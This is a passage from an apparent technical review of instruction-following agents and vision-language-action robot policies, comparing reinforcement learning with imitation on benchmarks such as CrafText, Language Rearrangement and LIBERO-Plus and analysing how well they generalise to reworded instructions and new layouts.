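With the training instructions, FiLM did best on the achievement and building tasks, but it lost much of that advantage when the instructions were reworded. On localisation tasks, it did no better than plain concatenation. This fits FiLM's formula, which can highlight a lake but cannot by itself pick out a spot two steps to the left of one.

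On conditional tasks, FiLM scored higher on new goals (0.17) than on the goals it had practised (0.07). New combinations can hardly be easier to understand than familiar ones, so the held-out goals were probably easier to carry out. On other tasks the held-out goals may have been harder to carry out, because success in Craftax depends heavily on what the agent has to find or build. Success averaged 0.90 on tasks involving trees and 0.01 on those involving coal, and it dropped from 0.78 to 0.20 when a row of crafting tables grew from two to three. Some of the measured loss on new goals may therefore have nothing to do with language. Training an agent directly on the held-out goals would show how much, but the experiment did not do this.

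The rewording test avoids this problem because its goals are the same as in training. For a row of two crafting tables, one agent succeeded 85% of the time when the instruction said "table", 46% when it said "crafting station" and 33% when it said "crafting platform", though the verbs in the instructions also changed.

Volovikova and colleagues also tested three language models of 24 to 32 billion parameters that had not been trained in the game. The models received a written description of the agent's surroundings instead of an image. On achievement tasks, the best model scored 0.21 for single milestones, 0.10 for several at once and 0.09 for combinations from the new-goal test. PPO-T+ scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.43. At least for models of that size, general knowledge about crafting and mining did not make up for the lack of training in the game.

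### A frozen language model that chooses actions

Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, combined the two by letting a language model learn to act from reward. At the centre of their agent, LLaRP, is LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters that stays frozen throughout. The policy is

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l) = D( LLM( E_T(l), E_V(o₁), …, E_V(oₜ) ) )

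E_T is the part of the language model that turns words into vectors. E_V turns each camera image into one vector of the same size, using a frozen image encoder followed by a small trained network. Each image therefore enters the language model like an extra word after the instruction, and the model can relate it to every word and to all the earlier images. D, another small trained network, converts the language model's output into a probability for each action. PPO adjusts only the two small networks, often called adapters.

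LLaRP represents each image as a single vector, so it has no map of positions on which to highlight an object the way FiLM does. It can work without one because its actions refer to objects and places by name. The agent chooses among 70 skills, such as "pick(apple)", "navigate(left counter)" and "open(fridge)", and the simulator carries them out.

Szot and colleagues trained LLaRP on their Language Rearrangement benchmark, in which a simulated robot finds and moves household objects. Programs generated 150,000 training instructions and 1,000 test instructions from templates. The agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and 5 for each useful intermediate step, with small penalties for impossible actions and for taking time. It had up to 32 actions to finish each task.

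They compared LLaRP with six other agents, and the table below includes the three that did best on new instructions. LLaRP-Scratch has the same kind of network, but with two billion parameters and no language pretraining. LSTM-Flan uses a pretrained language model, Flan-T5, to compress the instruction into one vector, which it passes to a recurrent network together with the image. Both learned from reward. The third agent is ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) without further training. It saw no images but received written feedback, for instance when an object was not where it had tried to pick it up. Success rates are in per cent:

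| Test | LLaRP | LLaRP-Scratch | LSTM-Flan | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training instructions | 99 | 90 | 98 | 57 |
| Same instructions, new houses | 96 | 90 | 95 | 52 |
| *Paraphrase group* | | | | |
| New word order and verbs | 92 | 59 | 85 | 58 |
| An irrelevant sentence added | 32 | 13 | 5 | 11 |
| A situation that implies the object | 34 | 4 | 15 | 10 |
| Object described by its looks | 26 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
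| Place described by its neighbour | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| *New-behaviour group* | | | | |
| Known object in a new kind of request | 95 | 58 | 83 | 61 |
| Three objects instead of two | 47 | 15 | 19 | 24 |
| "If the fridge is open…" | 39 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| "All the apples" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All tests below the first row take place in new houses. LLaRP averaged 38% on the paraphrase group, 45% on the new-behaviour group and 42% overall.

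### What new houses test

LLaRP lost only three points when given the same instructions in houses with different kitchen and furniture arrangements. Objects start in new positions in every episode, even in the first row, so Language Rearrangement, like CrafText, has no score for fully familiar layouts.

New houses test whether LLaRP can search for objects, but not whether it can handle them. When it chooses "pick(apple)" close enough to an apple, the apple teleports into the gripper, so the agent never has to aim, reach or grasp. Its near-perfect result therefore does not mean that it had solved the problem that makes robot arms fail when someone moves a bottle.

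In principle, a policy could also find and deliver any single named object without looking at an image. Szot and colleagues' instructions to ChatGPT list ten places where an object might be, three of them closed. Visiting all ten, opening the closed ones and trying to pick up the object at each would take 23 actions. Delivering it would take two more, which keeps the total within the limit of 32, and a failed attempt to pick up the object changes nothing in the house. ChatGPT, which could not see the house, succeeded in about half of the episodes in new houses.

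In a stricter version of the task, an impossible action ends the episode at once, and the agent has to declare when it has finished. LLaRP scored 56% on training instructions and 61% in new houses, so new houses again did not visibly lower its score. It had not finished learning after 700 million steps, so the drop from the less strict version shows that the stricter one is harder to learn, but not how well LLaRP could eventually do.

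### Paraphrases that require inference

The 38% on the paraphrase group averages LLaRP's 92% on ordinary rewording with four poor scores. Those four tests require more than recognising a synonym. "A screw is loose in the sofa, bring something to fix it" has the same success condition as a request to bring a screwdriver to the sofa, so it is a rewording by the definition used for LIBERO, but the agent also has to work out which tool the speaker needs. Similarly, "the receptacle to the right of the left counter" means the sink only to someone who knows the kitchen, and the training instructions contained no spatial terms.

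Some of these failures were specific to particular phrases, since LLaRP could handle other requests of the same kind. It wandered about when the instruction mentioned a "yellow round fruit" (a lemon) or a "purple fruit" (a plum), and it never picked up the right object when asked for something to clean a spill. A score of 26% or 34% may therefore reflect success on a few phrases and failure on several others, rather than partial success on all of them.

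Results in the new-behaviour group are just as uneven. The 95% success rate for known objects in a new kind of request tests recombination, because Szot and colleagues left objects such as the mug and the wrench out of simple pick-and-place instructions, but the agent had encountered them in other kinds of request. The agent had also practised every part of the three-object tasks, where its usual mistake was to move only two objects. With further training on such tasks, it reached nearly perfect success within 500,000 steps.

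LLaRP's score of 39% on conditional instructions is no evidence that it used the condition to choose an object. The instruction named one object to move if the fridge was open and another if it was closed. The fridge was open in half of the episodes, so an agent that always moved the first object could reach 50%. Szot and colleagues also observed that LLaRP did not check the fridge before acting.

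### What language pretraining added

Results for LLaRP-Scratch, which had no language pretraining, suggest that such pretraining helps far more with new instructions than with new houses. LLaRP-Scratch scored 90% both on training instructions and in new houses. Ordinary rewording cut its success to 59%, while LLaRP still reached 92%. Pretraining also made learning faster, with LLaRP needing between 50 and 100 million steps and LLaRP-Scratch about 500 million. However, LLaRP-Scratch also had less than a third as many parameters, so pretraining may not account for all of these differences.

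The size of the language model mattered too, but less. Replacing LLaMA-7B with the 13-billion-parameter version raised the overall score from 42% to 46%, but success with "all the apples" stayed at 0%.

Vocabulary may not fully explain LLaRP's advantage over LLaRP-Scratch, because pretrained weights also seem to make a large transformer easier to train from reward, whatever the task. Szot and colleagues also trained both models separately on each of 55 Atari games, which don't involve following varied instructions. The pretrained version did better on 43 of them, with average scores three to four times as high.

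LSTM-Flan and LLaRP both start from a pretrained language model, so comparing them gives some evidence of how joining language to vision in different ways affects generalisation. LSTM-Flan came close to LLaRP on ordinary rewording (85% against 92%) and on known objects in new requests (83% against 95%), but fell far behind when the instruction contained an irrelevant sentence (5% against 32%). LSTM-Flan summarises the whole instruction in one vector before the agent sees anything, so an extra sentence can displace relevant information, whereas LLaRP keeps every word available at every step. However, the two agents also use different language models and kinds of memory, so the way they join language to vision may not explain the whole difference.

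In a third comparison, LSTM-LLaMA used the same LLaMA model as LLaRP but compressed its output into one summary for a recurrent network, and it succeeded on only 31% of training instructions. This shows that a powerful language model is little use to an agent that cannot learn from the form in which it receives the model's output.

### Later agents on the same instructions

Szot and colleagues suspected that LLaRP's newly trained output network kept it from using all of the language model's knowledge. In that network, "pick(apple)" is one of 70 numbered options, with no built-in connection to the word "apple". *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (2024) introduced SemLang, which writes its actions in ordinary words, so the name of the skill uses the same tokens as the instruction. SemLang also learns from reward and starts from a model pretrained on both images and text.

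Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores, in *Think Twice, Act Once*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on about 10,000 successful runs of an earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning, so their policy learned by imitating that agent. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short justification for every action in these runs, and the policy learned to write its reasoning before it acts.

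They then added a verifier, a second copy of the model that they trained to tell correct actions from wrong ones. At each step the policy proposes 16 actions, the verifier judges each of them five times, and the robot takes the one with the best average. This table gives success in per cent and leaves out places described by their neighbours, which Singhi and colleagues did not test:

| Test | LLaRP | SemLang | Qwen with reasoning | With verifier |
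|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word order and verbs | 92 | 92 | 98 | 99 |
| An irrelevant sentence added | 32 | 66 | 85 | 92 |
| A situation that implies the object | 34 | 46 | 50 | 52 |
| Object described by its looks | 26 | 31 | 59 | 62 |
| Known object in a new kind of request | 95 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Three objects instead of two | 47 | 80 | 64 | 82 |
| "If the fridge is open…" | 39 | 46 | 42 | 48 |
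| "All the apples" | 0 | 2 | 25 | 34 |
| Average | 46 | 58 | 65 | 71 |

LLaRP's average is higher here (46%) than in the original work (42%), mainly because the test omitted here was one of its worst. The newer agents are far better at ignoring irrelevant sentences and recognise many more descriptions. Scores on conditional instructions hardly improved, and all four are still below the 50% an agent could get by always assuming the fridge is open.

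Written reasoning accounts for some of the progress. Without it, the same Qwen model averaged 58%, equal to SemLang, which has fewer than half as many parameters. The verifier helped only after special training. When Singhi and colleagues used a copy of the model without that training as the verifier, the average was 64%, no better than with no verifier.

Singhi and colleagues also trained a verifier that received no images, and it did just as well, at 71%. This suggests that most of the mistakes it caught were in interpreting the instruction or planning the steps, not in seeing. They point out that this verifier still had some information about the scene, because the policy's written reasoning describes it.

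Other successors are harder to compare. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) trained one model on 2.2 million recorded episodes from robots, games and phone apps, then trained it further with PPO in three simulated settings, including Language Rearrangement. The model reached 90% on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, with new instructions and a new background. It had learned CALVIN's tasks from demonstrations, since PPO training did not include them. In a separate task, the robot had to drive to an object and control its arm to pick it up, and the model succeeded 83% of the time in new scenes. This is a more demanding test of new layouts than LLaRP's because neither the robot nor the object is teleported.

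*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses only the new-houses test from Language Rearrangement and replaces the camera image with a sentence that lists nearby objects. Its results therefore don't cover vision or new instructions.

### Plans that survive rewording

The plans in CrafText failed when instructions were reworded because GPT-4 wrote each plan without knowing what the agent had practised. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called SuperIgor. A language model first builds a shared list of subtasks from the training instructions, giving each subtask one standard wording, and then uses the list to write several plans for every instruction. "Build a smelter" and "craft a furnace" should lead to the same subtask.

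The researchers use PPO to train an agent to carry out the plans, starting with plans that have a single subtask. The agent receives a reward only for completing a whole plan. The researchers then measure how often each plan succeeds, fine-tune the language model to make the successful plans more likely, and train the agent again.

SuperIgor scored 0.21 on training instructions that combine several goals and 0.20 on rewordings of them, so rewording barely lowered its score. On new combinations of goals it scored between 0.12 and 0.17. The earlier methods reached only 0.08 on the training combinations. All these scores are lower than in the original CrafText experiment because the rules are stricter. The agent fails if it reaches any milestone not included in the instruction, and it must declare when it is done.

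Adapting the planner to the agent seems to matter most for new goals. With the same amount of practice, success on new combinations was 0.17 when the language model learned from the agent's results and 0.11 when it stayed fixed. Agents trained on human-written plans did better on training combinations, at 0.43, but dropped to about 0.22 on new ones. Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues think SuperIgor's drop was smaller because its agent had practised several plans for each instruction. The drop may also have been smaller because SuperIgor started at only 0.21, which left less room to fall.

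## Learning from reward compared with learning from demonstrations

Most of the agents in generated worlds and simulated houses learned from reward, while most robot arms learned from demonstrations. Differences between the two groups could come from the training method or from the arms' harder motor problem. The Doom rooms allowed a fairer comparison, and in their hard mode the same gated network did far better after learning from reward than after imitation. Researchers have since compared the two methods on VLAs and found that learning from reward helps more reliably with physical changes than with changes in language.

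### What trial and error can teach

Suppose that an arm slips off the demonstrated path with a small probability ε at each of T steps. If it never finds its way back, a slip at step *t* spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about

Σ ε(T − t) ≈ εT² / 2

If the arm recovers from each slip within *k* steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is about εTk. With T = 80 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.4 if the arm recovers within five steps, compared with 3.2 if it never recovers. Liu and colleagues cite the quadratic growth in spoiled steps without recovery as a reason to expect imitation to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

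Moving an object makes errors more likely, because the arm has to reach somewhere it has not practised. An agent that has learned to recover from its own errors can succeed at a new position even if its first reach misses.

Recovery does not teach the meaning of words, and reward can do so only where the instruction determines which action succeeds. Suppose that a red block and a blue block are on the table, and the requested block is equally likely to be either one. An arm that picks at random earns an average reward of 0.5, so the critic predicts 0.5. Picking the requested block then has an advantage of +0.5, and picking the other has −0.5. PPO can use this difference to connect the words to the choice.

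To learn from reward, the agent still has to try the right object occasionally. When Fang and colleagues asked OpenVLA-OFT for a different object in a familiar scene, it completed the new task in 0.4% of episodes. At that rate, only about 3% of batches of eight attempts would contain a success to reinforce.

### One pick-and-place task, two training methods

Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning OpenVLA from reward with fine-tuning it from demonstrations, on a task of putting an object on a yellow plate. The training episodes varied the object, the positions and the table surface, but every instruction followed the same template.

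A motion planner supplied the demonstrations for the imitation version. The researchers tried datasets of a few hundred to 64,000 demonstrations and found that performance levelled off at about 16,000, so they used the model trained on that many for the comparison. The PPO version started from the model trained on 140 demonstrations. The researchers also tried GRPO and DPO, which are popular for training language models, but PPO did better than both.

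The tests changed one aspect of the task at a time. For new phrasing, the researchers wrote 16 templates such as "put the O where the R is" and "Can you put O on R?". For new positions, they placed both the object and the plate in a square frame around the training rectangle. Other tests changed the arm's starting pose, or moved the object to a random place at the fifth step of the episode. In the tests with two objects or two receptacles, the instruction determined which one was correct. The falls below are relative to each model's own familiar score:

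| Test | Demonstrations | PPO | Fall, demonstrations | Fall, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.781 | 0.938 | | |
| New phrasing | 0.672 | 0.891 | 14% | 5% |
| Object and plate out of range | 0.568 | 0.807 | 27% | 14% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 0.339 | 0.797 | 57% | 15% |
| Object jumps mid-episode | 0.286 | 0.745 | 63% | 21% |
| Two known objects | 0.615 | 0.750 | 21% | 20% |
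| Two unknown objects | 0.297 | 0.578 | 62% | 38% |
| Two unknown receptacles | 0.458 | 0.599 | 41% | 36% |

PPO had the higher success rate on every test. Whether it also generalised better depends on how far each model's success rate fell under new conditions, and some of those falls are uncertain. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) describes the usual evaluation on this benchmark as 64 episodes with each of three random seeds, or 192 in total. With that many episodes, the demonstration-trained model's fall exceeds PPO's by only about 1.2 standard errors for new phrasing (10.9 points against 4.7) and about 1.4 for out-of-range positions (21.3 against 13.1).

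The results are much clearer for the tests with a new arm pose and a jumping object. On each, the demonstration-trained model lost about 30 points more than the PPO-trained one, a difference of more than five standard errors. OpenVLA receives only the current image, so after the object jumps, it sees the arm in an unusual position relative to the object. The planner's direct paths contain few such images, while trial and error produces many. In Liu and colleagues' recordings, which are consistent with this explanation, the PPO-trained arm tried again after a failed grasp or a jump, while the demonstration-trained arm carried on despite its error.

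### Does the phrasing test measure language?

All 16 new templates keep the names of the object and the plate, and the table holds only one of each. A policy that ignores the instruction and puts whatever object it sees on the plate would pass. The test can show that unfamiliar wording disturbs the arm's movements, but not that the model understood the request.

The demonstration-trained model's errors also look more like disturbed movement than misunderstood instructions. New phrasing lowered its grasp accuracy from 0.922 to 0.885, a much smaller drop than in its success rate, so most of the extra failures happened after the arm had picked up the object. PPO had also trained on a single template, so its smaller drop might come from correcting such errors.

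The test with two known objects is a better measure of language understanding because the arm has to choose between them. Both models' success rates fell by about a fifth in this test. Their grasp accuracy, presumably the share of episodes in which they picked up the requested object, was similar, at 0.797 for the model trained on demonstrations and 0.823 for the one trained with PPO. Dividing these figures by each model's grasp accuracy with a single object gives a rough estimate that the demonstration model chose correctly 86% of the time and the PPO model 84%.

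PPO had a higher success rate with two objects mostly because it was better at completing the task after grasping the right one, doing so 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the demonstration-trained model. Some of the fall in success may also be unrelated to choosing between objects, since adding an unused receptacle to the table, with only one object to pick up, reduced each model's success rate by about 13% or 14%.

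Both models still chose far better than chance, although neither kind of fine-tuning had included a scene with two objects. They probably learned what the names meant during OpenVLA's earlier training on robot data or its pretraining on web data. Fine-tuning would then only have needed to preserve this knowledge, which it did.

A different group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested the PPO model again alongside an OpenVLA that had received only the initial warm-up on demonstrations. Success is in per cent, from 240 episodes per score:

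| Test | After warm-up | After PPO | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and plate out of range | 31.7 | 82.1 | 74% |
| New phrasing | 49.6 | 86.7 | 74% |
| Two known objects | 49.6 | 77.5 | 55% |

PPO therefore helped least on the test that depends most on language. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better choices and how much from better handling, but Liu and colleagues' grasp results suggest that much of it came from handling.

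The same work also let models keep learning during a test episode. A separate pretrained model used the images and the instruction to estimate how close the task was to completion, and each increase in this estimate served as reward. For the PPO model, this raised the success rate by 2.1 points on out-of-range positions, 3.3 on new phrasing and 5.0 when the object jumped. Each of these gains is small enough to be due to chance, but most of the tests showed some gain.

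### A stronger model from fewer demonstrations

The comparison might have been unfair to imitation. When Poyarkov and colleagues repeated the experiment, they trained on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped after 7,500 updates instead of 60,000. Their model did better than the published model trained on 16,000 demonstrations. More training on the planner's paths had apparently made the policy worse.

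They also tested three ways of combining demonstrations with reward. The simplest starts PPO from the demonstration-trained model. Another, RefKL, keeps that model as a fixed reference and penalises the new policy for moving away from it:

loss = L_PPO + β · KL( π_ref ‖ π )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ more. The weight β stays at 0.6 for the first 100,000 steps and then shrinks to zero by step 300,000. The third method, DataBC, replaces the penalty with an ordinary imitation loss on the recordings.

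These are the success rates, grouped by the kind of change:

| Training | Familiar | Action | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| PPO from the demonstration model, 1 million | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| RefKL, 1 million | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
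| DataBC, 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

If the groups follow the original benchmark, the "action" group combines out-of-range positions, new arm poses and objects that jump to new positions. The "language" group includes unfamiliar objects and receptacles as well as new phrasing, so it does not measure either rewording or grounding on its own.

The second row is the most informative. After a million steps, PPO was still worse than the demonstration-trained model in familiar conditions but 21 points better on action changes, so its advantage there cannot simply reflect greater skill at the task. The two were almost equal on language changes, and PPO was worse on visual changes.

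Starting PPO from the demonstration-trained model raised the familiar score but left success on action changes at 0.51. Poyarkov and colleagues suspect that a model closely fitted to the demonstrations is harder to change. It may also explore less, because a policy that already succeeds by following the planner's path leaves that path less often.

RefKL used the same demonstrations without this drawback, reaching 0.79 on action changes and matching the longer PPO run with half as many steps. The reference model provides feedback in whatever situations the learner reaches, including those caused by its mistakes, whereas recordings only cover the planner's path. This might explain why RefKL did slightly better than DataBC, though each score comes from only one or two training runs.

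### Rewarding different ways to succeed

If reward is useful because it gives the model varied experience, training could reward variety directly. *Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DRIVE. The model attempts the same task eight times from the same starting state. Each successful attempt earns a bonus for differing from the others, based on a similarity measure that allows for differences in speed.

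Suppose that three of the eight attempts succeed, and that their average similarities to the rest of the group are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. DRIVE rescales how much each differs from the group to 0, 0.5 and 1, then multiplies by a small weight such as 0.1. The bonuses are 0, 0.05 and 0.1, slightly reduced for longer episodes. Failed attempts earn no bonus, however unusual they are.

Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 with PPO, with and without this bonus, starting from models trained on demonstrations. They averaged success over LIBERO-Plus, the pick-and-place benchmark of Liu and colleagues, and two tasks for a two-armed robot. Each cell gives success under the conditions used for reward training, then under held-out conditions, in per cent:

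| Model | Demonstrations | PPO | PPO with DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 36.6 → 29.2 | 66.6 → 48.1 | 69.3 → 53.4 |
| π0.5 | 66.6 → 57.9 | 85.9 → 71.1 | 88.2 → 73.1 |

PPO raised success under held-out conditions by 18.9 points for π0 and 13.2 for π0.5, and DRIVE added another 5.3 and 2.0 points respectively. However, ordinary PPO widened the generalisation gap for π0 from 7.4 to 18.5 points. Comparing the gaps is not entirely fair, because the PPO training conditions may have been partly new to the demonstration-trained models. Still, the comparison shows that a large improvement from reward can be concentrated in the conditions used for training.

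The averages are weak evidence about rewording. In LIBERO-Plus, the training conditions included moved targets and extra objects. All the new wordings were held out, but the held-out score combines them with other changes such as camera angle and lighting. Each score also comes from a single training run. On a real robot, DRIVE raised average success from 64% to 75% under changed conditions (extra objects, new backgrounds and new lighting), but these tests did not include moved targets or reworded requests.

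The researchers found that as training with reward went on, attempts became more alike overall, but the successful ones became more varied. To collect 64 successes per starting state, π0 needed an average of 258 attempts after training on demonstrations and 123 after PPO. The PPO-trained model covered more of the known ways to succeed when given only a few attempts, but the demonstration-trained model covered more when given 32 or more.

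Those known ways came from the demonstration-trained model's own successes, which favours that model in the long run. A measure of variety that did not use them was slightly higher for PPO when both models had 64 successes, but the difference could be due to chance. The clearest effect of reward was therefore to make successful behaviour more frequent, and the model could already produce much of that behaviour.

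### Why RIPT-VLA gained no robustness

In the tests by Fei and colleagues, RIPT-VLA did no better than OpenVLA-OFT. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025) made this version of RIPT-VLA by further training OpenVLA-OFT from reward (*Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*), so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the reward training.

The scores differ by less than three points on each of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. RIPT-VLA scored 1.4 points lower on reworded instructions and 0.6 lower on changed layouts. With about 2,000 test tasks for each, both differences could be due to chance.

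RIPT-VLA learns from groups of attempts with the same starting state and instruction. An attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and its advantage is its own reward minus the average reward of the others:

A = R − average R of the other attempts

If every attempt in a group succeeds, every advantage is zero, and the algorithm discards the group. OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in 96.7% of episodes on standard LIBERO. If each start were equally hard and each group had eight attempts, about 76% of groups would contain only successes. The algorithm keeps sampling until it finds groups with both successes and failures, but the policy can only learn from these how to fix its few remaining failures. The extra training reduced the failure rate from 3.3% to 2.5%.

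Reward training usually started from states in the demonstrations, so it added few new layouts. OpenVLA-OFT could also usually earn reward without getting better at understanding instructions, because in most LIBERO scenes the task is clear from the scene alone.

The algorithm can have a large effect when the model has more to learn. Tan and colleagues started with a model that had seen one demonstration and succeeded in less than 4% of episodes. Within 15 rounds of reward training, it succeeded in 97%. The model improved at the task, but we cannot infer from this how the arm would cope with a large displacement.

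Fei and colleagues improved another version of OpenVLA-OFT on both changed layouts and reworded instructions by training it on additional, more varied demonstrations. Reward training on the old starting states had not produced these improvements. The added demonstrations also raised the model's success with new starting poses of the arm from 21.7% to 30.3%, although none of them varied the pose. Some of these gains may come from the extra training, since no control model was trained equally long on the original data.

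### Breadth of experience or choice of algorithm?

An agent's physical experience can be broad because episodes start from many layouts or because the agent reaches many states within an episode. Reward training guarantees neither, but it allows the agent to leave the demonstrated path.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, both methods took their starting layouts from the same rectangle. The numbers of episodes were also similar. In the repeat by Poyarkov and colleagues, PPO's two million steps, at 80 steps per episode, amount to 25,000 episodes, compared with the original 16,000 demonstrations. Even 64,000 demonstrations brought no clear improvement, so a shortage of starting layouts is unlikely to explain PPO's advantage.

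Behaviour within the episodes differed more. Liu and colleagues plotted the arm's paths during training and found that PPO covered a wider part of the workspace and more gripper angles, while the imitation paths clustered along the planner's routes. This fits the large differences between the two methods on new arm poses and on objects that change position mid-episode. It is also compatible with Li, Liu and colleagues' finding that attempts grow more alike, because early attempts can vary widely even if the final behaviour is narrow.

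The evidence that PPO's advantage comes from covering a wider range of states is still indirect. Researchers could test this by having the planner demonstrate recoveries from thousands of bad arm positions, then training a model on those demonstrations by imitation alone. If that model matched PPO, the range of states would explain the advantage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planner recordings may lack the variety of human ones.

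The range of starting layouts also matters. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* found that widening this range during reward training brought π0.5 closer to the model trained on 50 human demonstrations. Neither method is always better on layout tests, because the result depends on what each agent experienced in training.

Breadth can also be used more efficiently if training specifies how the agent should respond to it. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, point out that a reward for success says little about which visual changes should affect the action. For each camera image *o*, their method PAIR-VLA creates one version with a different background and no irrelevant objects (*o*_same), and another with the target moved (*o*_moved). It then adds two terms to the PPO loss:

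α · KL( π(o) ‖ π(o_same) ) − β · min( c, KL( π(o) ‖ π(o_moved) ) )

Minimising the loss keeps the action the same when only the surroundings change and makes it different when the target moves. The limit *c* stops the second term from growing without bound. That term does not specify the correct new movement, so the agent still has to learn it from reward. Over a range of visual changes, including new target poses, PAIR-VLA's average success was higher than ordinary PPO's by 16.62 points for π0.5 and 9.10 points for OpenVLA. These tests did not include new instructions.

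For language, the relevant breadth of training data is the number of different requests that fit one scene. Fine-tuning on too few can damage abilities the model already has. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 without fine-tuning on a real two-armed robot moved towards the objects it was asked to pick up but failed to grasp them. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations of picking up objects mostly fixed the grasp but made the model worse at following instructions. For example, it took a green cube when asked for a purple one. The model also lost the ability to place objects, with a success rate of 0%.

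Reward training on a single kind of request could allow the same loss, since forgetting how to place objects does not lower the reward if no episode involves placing them. A fair comparison of how the two methods teach language would train one copy of the model from demonstrations and another from reward, with several objects on the table and each requested equally often. Liu and colleagues used two objects in the test but not in training, so their results show how well each method preserved the model's grounding, not how well either could have taught it.

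## Changes to robot models that repair one failure or the other

Changing part of a model and repeating both tests can show whether the two failures have the same cause. If a change raises success on new instructions but not on moved objects, the two tests probably depend on different parts of the model. However, an unchanged score doesn't rule out an improvement in one part of the model, because a second fault can hide it. Suppose an arm aims for the right block in 60% of episodes with moved objects, but completes only 5% of those reaches. Perfect aim would raise its success from 3% to 5%, a difference that most robot experiments are too small to detect.

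Several research groups proposed changes of this kind in late 2025 and 2026, all for models that learn from demonstrations.

### Keeping the sentence out of the motor part

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a small VLA called w²VLA, short for "where-what-VLA". A separate language model, the planner, turns the user's request into commands that each contain a skill and an object, such as "pick up" and "banana". The motor part of w²VLA never receives the user's original sentence.

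The object's name tells the arm where to go. A frozen vision-language network turns the name into a vector *e* and each small patch of the image into a vector vⱼ. The weight of patch *j* is

mⱼ = exp(vⱼ · e / 0.05) / Σₖ exp(vₖ · e / 0.05)

Dividing by 0.05 sharpens the contrast between patches. If the similarity vⱼ · e is 0.30 at one patch and 0.20 at another, the first gets about seven times the weight. The resulting heatmap scales and shifts the network's record of the arm's recent positions, as in FiLM, and the skill's vector then does the same. The motor part also receives ordinary image features, but training hides them half the time, which stops it from inferring the task from an object's appearance.

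Tsagkas and colleagues taught a real arm two tasks at a time, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by five centimetres, using 16 demonstrations of each. They then swapped the skills, for example by asking the arm to rotate the banana. Each attempt could score one point for choosing the right object, one for the right behaviour and one for finishing. On swapped tasks, w²VLA scored 91.7% of the points and π0.5 scored 38.2%. OTTER, a VLA that also keeps its vision-language network frozen but feeds everything to its motor part as one sequence, scored 30.6%. All three scored between 93% and 96% on the trained tasks. On the swapped tasks, π0.5 and OTTER mostly chose the right object and then repeated that object's old task, which would score 33% if done every time.

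In the scenario the researchers examined more closely, the score on swapped tasks depended on both main parts of the design. It fell from 94.4% to 58.3% when training no longer hid the image features, and to 55.6% when the network processed the skill before the location.

To test rewording and layout separately, the researchers trained w²VLA on all forty LIBERO tasks and ran it on LIBERO-Plus. Some of LIBERO's objects look nothing like their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), which caused problems for the heatmap. On the ten tasks of the Object suite, its peak missed the target in all 3,775 steps the researchers checked. They therefore took the objects' positions from the simulator, so the scores are an upper limit on what w²VLA could achieve by itself.

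w²VLA succeeded in 88.6% of episodes under the usual conditions, 88.6% with reworded instructions and 67.3% with changed layouts. Rewording costs nothing because the planner gives the motor part the same command whatever the wording. As Tsagkas and colleagues point out, this is a property of the interface and not of the motor part, and a planner that misread a request would bring the loss back. In CrafText, GPT-4's plans did seem to change with the wording. The w²VLA planner should vary less, since it has to choose from a fixed list of skills.

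The layout score is more informative about the motor part. OTTER, which uses the same kind of vision-language network, lost 56.6 points when instructions were reworded and 24.9 when layouts changed. w²VLA lost no points when instructions were reworded but still lost 21.3 when layouts changed. The simulator supplied the position of every target, so failure to find the objects can't explain this loss. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute it to a motor part that cannot adapt its path to unfamiliar positions.

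Some of the drop in success on new layouts may still involve language. In the Spatial suite the skill names a place, as in "pick up next to the ramekin and place on the plate", and the motor part could link that phrase to a remembered path. The heatmap also makes the policy vulnerable to a new problem, camera movement. Success fell to 9.8% when the camera moved, because the policy had learned from only one viewpoint which movement suits each part of the image.

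### Encoding the sentence without the picture

Yin and Zhang found that when someone reworded an instruction, VLA-Adapter's internal signals often still encoded the right task, but its action network mishandled the changed signals. Part of the change came from processing the instruction together with the camera image. When they gave the language model a fixed dummy image, while the action network still received the real one, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%.

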